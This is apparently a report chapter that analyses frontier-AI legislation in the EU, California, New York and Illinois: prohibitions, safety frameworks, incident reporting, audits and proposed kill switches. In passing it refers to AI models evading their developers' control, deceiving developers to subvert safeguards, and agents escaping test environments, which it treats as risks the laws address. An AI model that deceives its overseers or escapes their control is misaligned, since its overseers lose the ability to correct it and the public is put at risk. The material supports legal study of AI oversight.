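Since February 2025, the EU has also had red lines in Article 5 of the AI Act, which prohibits certain practices outright, including social scoring and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* also lists emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the use of biometric data to infer a person's political opinions or sexual orientation. An employer that uses AI to read its workers' emotions cannot make this lawful by showing that the system is accurate and secure. Exceptions, such as monitoring a pilot's fatigue, depend on the system's purpose rather than the quality of its safeguards.

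Under Article 99, the maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is more than twice the maximum for failing to control a systemic risk. National authorities enforce most of the bans, while the AI Office is responsible for systems whose developer also made the underlying model.

The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law that amended the AI Act and postponed some of its other rules, adds two bans from 2 December 2026, described in Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, with a defence under national law for people who have a legal right to do so.

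Legislators had pushed for a ban since a scandal in late 2025 over users prompting Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. The Commission had not proposed one. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the member states' governments and the European Parliament each included a version in their negotiating positions in March 2026. The final law followed within four months. The EU can evidently agree on a prohibition quickly when the harm has already happened and has identifiable victims, which is mostly not the case for catastrophic risks from AI.

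However, the new bans are red lines for only some developers. The May agreement between Parliament and governments, summarised in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), forbids companies to market a system for the purpose of making such material, and people to use one for it. It also forbids marketing a system "without reasonable safety measures" to prevent such material. The ban covers an app built to undress people whatever filters it has, so safety measures (*m*) are not part of that rule. But a developer may sell a general image generator if its filters are reasonable, so the rule there does depend on *m*.

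Neither the old bans nor the new ones prohibit a model for its capabilities. Article 5 does not mention models that could help a novice make a pathogen, attack a power grid or copy themselves to other servers. Manipulation, which both Article 5 and the Code address, is the clearest example. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm, but the Code allows a developer to release a model that could manipulate large populations if its safeguards make the risk acceptable.

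In October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She presented this as her opinion, and the AI Act contains no such rule.

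## California: from a vetoed prohibition to SB 53

California's legislature tried to forbid the release of dangerous models before it required developers to write risk thresholds. The prohibition was part of Senate Bill 1047, which both houses passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. Its author, the San Francisco senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53 in 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. SB 53 requires the largest developers to keep the commitments they make in their own safety documents, but it does not ban any model.

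### What SB 1047 would have forbidden

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million, along with the largest modifications of such models. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human supervision.

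This was stricter than a duty to have thresholds, but it was not a red line, because safeguards counted. A developer could have sold a model capable of explaining how to make a nerve agent if its filters reduced the remaining risk to a reasonable level, so *m* stayed in the inequality. The difference was in *T*, the limit, which the legislature had set with the word "unreasonable". A court would have decided what that meant for a particular model, and a company could not have raised the limit by editing its own policy.

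Before training a model, a developer would still have had to write a safety and security protocol precise enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it, and to make sure that its staff carried it out as written. A court could have considered how good the protocol was, how faithfully the company followed it and how it compared with competitors' protocols, but none of these factors would have been conclusive. A company with a lax protocol could therefore have followed it fully and still broken the law.

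Before it began training, the developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its control. The definition did not cover copies on other people's computers, so a company that had published its weights did not need a way to disable those copies. Critics nonetheless called the requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

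The developer would have described in its protocol when it would shut a model down, but the Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction, which can order a company to stop an activity. If a violation caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. Yearly independent audits would have started in 2026.

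### The veto and the expert report

Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill, as Gluck reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's choice of targets. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". It also ignored where a company used a model, so strict standards would apply to a large model even when it performed basic functions. He also wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

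Newsom rejected the views that there was no problem to solve and that California should leave the issue to Washington. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He did not argue in his veto message that a company should be free to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties.

Newsom recruited experts to advise the state on the day he vetoed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared in June 2025. The report took no position on any bill and recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Developers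 would publish their safety practices, and outside evaluators, protected whistleblowers and an incident-reporting system would help show whether the published claims were true.

The experts argued for disclosure partly because companies revealed so little. In a 2024 transparency index, 14 major developers scored an average of 31% for what they disclosed about reducing risks. The experts also pointed to the tobacco industry, which had delayed rules to protect consumers by suppressing research into its own products.

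The report also described dangers that had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one comparison, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This evidence would have supported a stricter law at least as well as a transparency law. Bommasani and colleagues also warned that transparency is often insufficient without verification, partly because developers cannot disclose risks of their own models that they do not fully understand.

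Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the report's recommendations, but late amendments removed much of the verification. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the provisions that were dropped. An earlier version had required independent audits from 2030, set a maximum penalty of $10 million, let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered, and protected contractors who reported dangers. Newsom signed the amended bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. California returned to the subject of audits in separate laws in 2026.

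### Who has to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes most of its duties only on large frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

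Newsom signed a law more open to his own objection than the bill he had vetoed. SB 53 kept the compute threshold and added a test of company size, so a small company with a dangerous model has few duties, and none if the model stays below 10^26 operations. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained about this before the final vote. They quoted the governor's own experts, who had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size and had cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of what such thresholds miss. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, defends the choice, arguing that the heaviest burdens fall on the most powerful and potentially most dangerous developers. The legislature conceded in the act that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need to pass another law.

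The act provides for a review that could correct the mismatch. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code requires it to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Only the legislature can adopt the changes. The California Governor's Office (2025) described the review as producing recommendations for updating the law, but the statute confines it to those three definitions. The department can propose that more companies should have risk thresholds, but the review does not cover how strict those thresholds should be.

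The duties concern catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
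- evade the control of its developer or user.

These correspond roughly to three of the four risks that every signatory of the EU Code must assess. California's act omits the fourth, harmful manipulation of large populations. It also excludes lawful federal government activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

### What a framework must describe

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. Five directly concern decisions about a model. The company must explain how it sets and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies mitigations, how it reviews its assessments and mitigations before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of internal use, including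 the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The other five subjects are the security of unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance, the use of national and international standards, and updates to the framework.

The act leaves the substance of all ten to the company. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Unlike the EU Code, it does not require a safety margin or multiple tiers of thresholds, though a framework "may include" such tiers. It also does not require a company to say in its framework that it will withhold a model that crosses a threshold. A framework that promised only to "consider further mitigations" would probably satisfy the law.

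A large developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. In both the framework and the report, the developer may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the unredacted text for five years. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not give the Attorney General a right to see the unredacted text on request.

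### Internal use, incidents and whistleblowers

California's law covers models that a company uses only internally, over which the European Commission's powers are in doubt. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. The summaries are confidential, and the office must protect them from unauthorised access. The act does not specify what the office should do if a summary is alarming, and does not authorise it to order safeguards or stop the company from using the model.

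All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require that somebody has already been harmed or that a catastrophic risk has materialised. If spies steal a model's weights, the developer need not report the theft under SB 53 until it leads to death or injury. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a theft within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The fourth kind of incident in SB 53 is deception by a model, which is reportable even if no one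 has been hurt. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send its users monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

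The final text gives this protection only to employees, although the Future of Privacy Forum says that contractors have it too. The law therefore leaves out many of the people best placed to notice a problem, such as the outside specialists companies hire to attack their models before release.

A large frontier developer that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for this penalty. It applies to missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failure to comply with the company's own framework. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law without risking this penalty.

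### Complying with one's own framework

SB 53 goes beyond disclosure by requiring a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Before this, as the governor's experts had pointed out, a company that released a model in breach of its own safety policy might not have broken any law. If a company has promised not to deploy a certain kind of model, that promise is now enforceable.

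Suppose the invented company from the EU example is a large frontier developer in California. Its new model scored 53% and, with the 10-point margin, counted as tier 2, which the framework reserves for vetted security companies. But the company releases it to everyone.

The Attorney General could sue, and would have a simpler case than under SB 1047. He would need the text of the framework, the test score and the date of release, but would not have to convince a court that the model poses an unreasonable risk, a question on which experts would disagree.

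But the company could have avoided the lawsuit by changing the framework first. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. As in the EU example, it could cut the margin to 5 points on Monday and release the model as tier 1 on Tuesday. The public might not see the new framework for another four weeks, whereas the EU's AI Office would receive it within five business days.

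It is not entirely clear that this manoeuvre would be lawful, because the act does not say when a change takes effect. The Attorney General could argue that "write", "comply with" and "publish" all refer to the same document, so a company remains bound by the published version until it publishes another. The company would reply that allowing 30 days to publish a change makes sense only if the change already applies.

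Two other provisions make a quiet change harder. On the day of release, the company must publish a transparency report that includes the steps it took to fulfil its framework. If that report implied that the model had passed with a 10-point margin, it could be a materially misleading statement, which the act separately prohibits. The framework must also describe how the company updates it, and the company must follow that procedure. If the framework requires a board vote and 60 days' public notice before the company loosens a threshold, an overnight change would itself be a violation. But the company chooses the procedure, and it can instead write that management may revise the framework at any time.

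The act sets no standard for the justification either. A company could apparently weaken its framework merely because a competitor had released something equally dangerous, a reason that Anthropic's 2023 policy ruled out.

### A real duty or only disclosure

Supporters of SB 53 can say that it solved a problem that publication alone had not. Companies had published frameworks since 2023, but *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) noted that it often remained unclear whether they followed them. Anthropic, which backed the bill, wrote to the legislature that developers of increasingly powerful models could otherwise face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. The law makes it riskier to do this without disclosing it. The duty to comply also strengthens the whistleblower provisions, because an employee who reports that a company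 has not followed its framework is now reporting a violation of the act.

The legislature itself presented the law mostly as a disclosure measure. It named it the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and declared its intent "to create more transparency", adding that safety will also depend on developers taking due care. SB 1047 would have made due care a legal duty, but SB 53 does not. *More on SB 53*, an essay by a critic of both bills, considers SB 53 less onerous because it requires companies to explain themselves and does not regulate how they develop models. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the act against ten principles of AI governance. It called the act foundational but limited and asked whether rules centred on disclosure are adequate for catastrophic risks.

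The duty to comply is weakest in the case that matters most, when a company wants to release a model against its own rules. The company can break its framework and risk a penalty, or amend the framework and risk only criticism, and a well-advised company will amend it. The penalty will therefore probably fall on companies that break their promises through carelessness or do not want to admit a change in public. Even then, $1 million is just 0.2% of the revenue at which a company counts as large, whereas the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is at least €15 million. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies thought $1 million excessive for a paperwork error and asked that companies get 60 days to correct mistakes, but the legislature did not grant this.

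SB 53 may also reward vague promises. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to use an "appropriate" margin than to show that it used a 5-point margin after promising 10. SB 1047 would have required protocols objective and detailed enough for a third party to check, and SB 53 has no equivalent requirement. The duty to publish partly counters this, since researchers and journalists can compare frameworks and criticise a company whose promises have become vaguer.

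SB 53's penalty clause also omits injunctions, which SB 1047 listed among the Attorney General's remedies. The omission is probably deliberate, because SB 53 does let whistleblowers ask a court for an injunction. The act preserves remedies under other laws, so the Attorney General might be able to seek an injunction under one of them. But after a company has released a model in breach of its framework, SB 53 itself lets him seek only money.

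The Attorney General would first have to find out about the breach. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) compares the act with the older way of controlling dangerous technologies such as nuclear power, which relies on inspections and verification. California has no inspectors for frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions, and quotes Newsom's admission that the bill "does a little, not enough". In the example, the published documents might show the 10-point margin and the public release but leave out the 53% score, so the Attorney General would probably need to learn of it from an employee.

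## New York: how the RAISE Act lost its ban on unsafe deployment

Nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York's legislature passed a very similar rule. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but only after lawmakers had agreed to replace nearly all of it. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 and omits the ban. Most of its wording comes from SB 53, but it also creates a state office that can write further rules for developers.

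### What the legislature passed in June 2025

A single sentence of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk ...". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. If somebody else inflicted the harm, such as a terrorist following a model's instructions, the developer was responsible only if it had contributed substantially to the harm, could have foreseen what that person would probably do, and could have prevented it through better design, security or safety procedures.

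As in SB 1047, the word "unreasonable" set the limit *T*, and safeguards counted in judging whether the risk exceeded it, so the rule was not a red line. A separate clause required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment.

The invented company in the earlier examples could not have escaped this ban by cutting its safety margin, because a court would have judged the release itself and treated the company's own tiers as evidence at most. The Attorney General, Letitia James, could have asked for an injunction as well as a penalty. But she would have had to show that a model completing 53% of simulated attacks could plausibly cause 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

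The ban also covered models that a developer did not release, because "deploy" included the developer's own use, except for training, development, evaluation and legal compliance. A company that withheld a model from the public but used it to run part of its business would have had to meet the same standard.

| | Text passed in June 2025 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs; also models distilled from these for over $5 million | More than 10^26 operations |
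| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for such models | Annual revenue over $500 million |
| Harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Deploying a model with an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No rule |
| Safeguards | Must be appropriate to prevent an unreasonable risk | Developer describes them in its framework |
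| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Injunction | Available to the Attorney General | No provision |

Some changes strengthened the law. The final Act covers smaller disasters and requires developers to report on the risks of using their models internally. But it dropped the clause on distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output). A large developer could distil a dangerous model into a cheap one with similar abilities, and the final Act would not cover the copy unless its own training exceeded 10^26 operations. Newsom had objected that SB 1047 left out small but dangerous models, and the dropped clause would have covered some of them.

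Lawmakers seem to have dropped yearly outside audits before the bill reached the governor, although many accounts also blame the rewrite for their loss. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* states that the original act required such audits and protected whistleblowers, but the text that the legislature passed did neither. Instead of outside audits, it required developers to review their own safety protocols once a year. Opponents' complaints in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* show that an earlier version did require audits.

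### How the governor rewrote it

A governor of New York can agree to sign a bill the legislature has passed if the legislature agrees to pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that changes the first. No law requires the legislature to keep this agreement, but according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025), no legislature has broken one. Hochul had used chapter amendments more than any of her predecessors, on roughly one in seven of the bills she received.

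City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that Hochul proposed replacing the whole RAISE Act with the exact wording of SB 53. The sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, won back a few stricter provisions. They had little bargaining power, since a veto would probably have left them with no law. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 with a memo that recorded her concerns and made her signature conditional on the changes. On 8 January 2026, Gounardes introduced *An act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which removed the ban he had sponsored. Hochul signed it on 27 March.

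The technology industry had fought the bill from the start. The coalition in R Street's letter objected to regulating models before their release, and predicted "unworkable burdens" on developers and harm to New York's technology sector. It also feared that developers might need official approval for new models. The version passed in June did not require approval. A developer would have judged the risk itself and faced a lawsuit if it judged badly. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, technology lobbying groups kept up their resistance and promised more pressure on lawmakers who regulate AI.

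After Hochul signed the law, the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) praised her for aligning it with California's, calling the alignment "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws a week earlier, so conflicts between state laws were then a prominent complaint. The industry got most of what it wanted, but this does not prove that lobbying changed the governor's mind, since she may have preferred a common standard anyway.

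The argument for a common standard makes sense for paperwork, since a company can now write one framework and one set of reports for both states. It is a much weaker argument against the ban, because California's law does not require a company to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk. New York's rule would have been stricter, but a developer could have obeyed both laws by withholding such a model or adding safeguards.

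In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsors presented the result as an advance and stressed the protections that go beyond California's, above all a dedicated office funded by fees on developers. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, applauded both states but told IAPP that their laws should be "the starting point, not the finish line". Edwards (2026) was harsher in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, writing that companies now only have to warn about unsafe models in their safety plans. This overstates the duty, because the Act does not require developers to warn about any particular model in those plans. Any warning would appear in the transparency report, where a large developer must summarise its risk assessments and their results.

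### Eight days in March

New York briefly had a ban on unsafe deployment because Hochul signed the original bill before the amendment. The original act was to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. *New York § 1424* (2026), Counsel Stack's database copy of one of the act's sections, gives the same date. Eight days later, the amendment postponed the original act to 1 January 2027.

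From 19 to 26 March, it was formally illegal to deploy a frontier model in New York if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban probably had no practical effect. Developers knew that lawmakers had agreed to remove it, and the Attorney General had little reason to build a case on a rule that would soon stop applying. The amendment prevents the ban from returning in January by repealing the old text on the day the postponed act takes effect. The official statute page, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), shows only the new article, with an effective date of 1 January 2027.

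### What is stricter than in California

The final Act requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, the same wording as SB 53. The Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its own framework, as well as for missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million for every violation in California.

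New York adopted SB 53's weaknesses along with its wording. There too, the hypothetical company could probably halve its margin just before a release and publish the change up to 30 days later. The June 2025 text had made the company's protocol one of several duties, including the ban on unsafe deployment. In the final Act, only a company's own framework limits what it may release.

New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's 24-hour alert for imminent danger also applies in New York, but according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), it does not replace the report to the state. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents.

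The shorter deadline matters less than it seems, because New York also adopted California's narrow definition of an incident. The June 2025 text would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, rather than at a user's request, in a way that showed an increased risk of critical harm. An agent that breaks out of a test environment and attacks another company might well have qualified. Under the final Act, if nobody is hurt and no catastrophic risk has materialised, the developer has to report the escape only if the model deceived it in the way SB 53 describes.

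New York also requires registration, which California does not. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The statement names the company's contacts and owners, including, if the company is private, anyone who holds 5% or more of it. The developer must also pay its share of the cost of administering the Act.

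This is the only provision of the final Act that makes running a frontier model unlawful, and its condition is unrelated to how dangerous the model is. The specific penalty is also tiny, since the state can charge an unregistered developer $1,000 a day, while the smallest company that counts as large takes in about $1.4 million a day. The Attorney General might also seek the higher penalties by arguing that the missing statement is a document the company failed to submit. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register.

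The RAISE Act has none of the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53. In September 2026 the New York Attorney General's office publicised an online portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development, but the Act does not protect them from being dismissed for using it.

### DIGIT and its power to write rules

The oversight body is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the state's Department of Financial Services. The June 2025 text would have required developers to send safety protocols and incident reports to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, and it created no specialised office. DIGIT receives the incident reports and, every three months, summaries of large developers' assessments of the risks from internal use. Developers can request a different schedule, subject to the office's agreement.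 The office can pass what it receives to the Attorney General or other authorities. From January 2028 it must also report yearly, and can recommend changes to the law in those reports.

DIGIT's most important power may be its power to make rules. It can adopt regulations to carry out the Act, and it may consider additional reporting and publication requirements, including a duty to send frameworks to the office. California's emergency services office has no comparable power. DIGIT could perhaps use this power to deal with last-minute changes to a framework. If it required developers to submit every new version before it took effect, the invented company could no longer halve its margin and tell the state weeks later. The Act's 30-day deadline, which a company might cite in objection, applies to publication, not to a confidential submission to the regulator.

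The Act does not, however, authorise DIGIT to approve a framework, reject one as too lax, test a model or suspend its release. A regulation setting a maximum acceptable risk would be hard to defend as implementing the Act, which lets each developer define its own thresholds. DIGIT can make a company's decisions more visible, but it would need a new law to overrule them.

Hochul set out a broader role for the office in her State of the State address in January 2026. DIGIT was to be the state's central authority on digital safety, also covering social media, algorithmic pricing and chatbots (JD Supra, *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda*). It got its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, only in September. Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company, became deputy director (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire,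 Gov. Hochul announces*). The state budget provides $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the Act (Finance.ua, *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*), but officials had not said how many people the office would employ.

On 10 November 2026 the state opened the portal where large developers must register by 1 January. Hochul also opened a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The centre could partly make up for the lack of inspectors, which also limits California's law. But the Act gives the centre no right to access unreleased models, so it will depend on developers' cooperation to evaluate them.

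A week later, James announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit matters because only the Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its own framework. DIGIT can impose penalties itself only when a developer fails to register, give correct information or pay the fee.

### The proposed kill switch

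At the press conference on 21 September where she introduced Gilman, Hochul also said the state could look into AI "kill switches", which would shut down a model in an emergency. Her announcement followed several cases in which AI agents escaped from test environments. Edwards called it a significant about-face for a governor who had watered down the RAISE Act only a year earlier. Asked whether she regretted the changes, Hochul did not answer directly, according to World Journal's *霍楚推進AI安全法 擬研究「緊急關閉機制」*. She said the law could still be strengthened and the legislature might act in its next session.

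A kill switch could mean either a technical capability that developers must maintain or a legal power for the state to order a shutdown. A bill in Congress by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran takes the first approach and would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or fully shut down their systems. Edwards says either the companies or the government could have the switch. If only the companies have it, a developer that thinks its model is safe will not use it, and the state gains no power to stop that developer. SB 1047 had combined both approaches by requiring a shutdown capability and letting the Attorney General seek an injunction.

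Even a switch controlled by the government would not replace the ban, because it would be useful once a model was out of control or causing harm, whereas the June 2025 text would have forbidden the release of an unreasonably risky model before anything had gone wrong. Hochul had said only that she would study the idea of a switch, which left open what would count as an emergency and who would declare one.

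Gounardes introduced two more detailed bills, both of which were in committee in September. One, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law*, would have an outside verifier check whether a large developer complies with its framework. The developer would hire the verifier, who would not assess whether the framework is strict enough. His other bill would address that problem by having the state set minimum standards for frameworks. The stricter the standards, the less freedom developers would have to choose *T*.

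A further bill, known as RAISE Act 2.0, would fine developers up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. A repeated violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million, three times the highest penalty in the June 2025 text. The bill would also require yearly outside safety audits, quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out, and a senior officer's certification of the company's filings. It would extend the law's main duties to any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, including those now exempt because they have little revenue. None of the reported provisions would restore the ban on deploying an unreasonably risky model.

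## Illinois: independent audits of developers' own frameworks

Illinois has enacted the kind of outside check that Gounardes has proposed for New York. On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that no other state had required this. The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, but the company still decides how much risk that framework allows.

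Most of the act repeats California's SB 53, including its definitions of a large frontier developer and of catastrophic risk. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the registration duty and the maximum penalties match New York's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later, although lawmakers had first planned to start them in 2027. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, lawmakers also amended the rules on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets, partly to meet concerns from Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported the bill.

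### How the audit works

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Under Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Illinois does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones, so the developer first judges whether a candidate qualifies.

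The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The act does not mention access to the model, so an auditor and a company could disagree about whether the auditor needs to rerun a test to check its result or whether the company's records of the test are enough. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* says the law enables independent inspections of AI systems, but the text does not clearly provide for them.

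The audit covers all of Section 10, which includes the framework, the transparency report for each new model, the summaries of risks from internal use that the company sends to the state, and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The 72-hour reporting duty is in another section, so the audit does not cover it directly. However, the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor can check whether the company followed that description.

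The auditor must state in the report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and, where appropriate, recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's "internal controls" in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The act does not define "internal controls" (DLA Piper, 2026). In ordinary auditing, they are the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff follow its rules, such as requiring a second signature before a release.

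Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the emergency management agency. Officials can request access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. The act exempts unredacted copies held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during a lawsuit.

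An adverse finding carries no penalty of its own. The act penalises a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework, so the Attorney General could use an adverse report as evidence that the developer broke its framework and seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. The developer has no deadline for correcting the problem, need not accept the auditor's recommendations, and may keep the model on the market. The auditor has no duty to warn the state, and the developer's confidentiality terms may forbid it to. Officials might therefore first learn of a serious breach from the developer's publication, a month after the auditor reported it.

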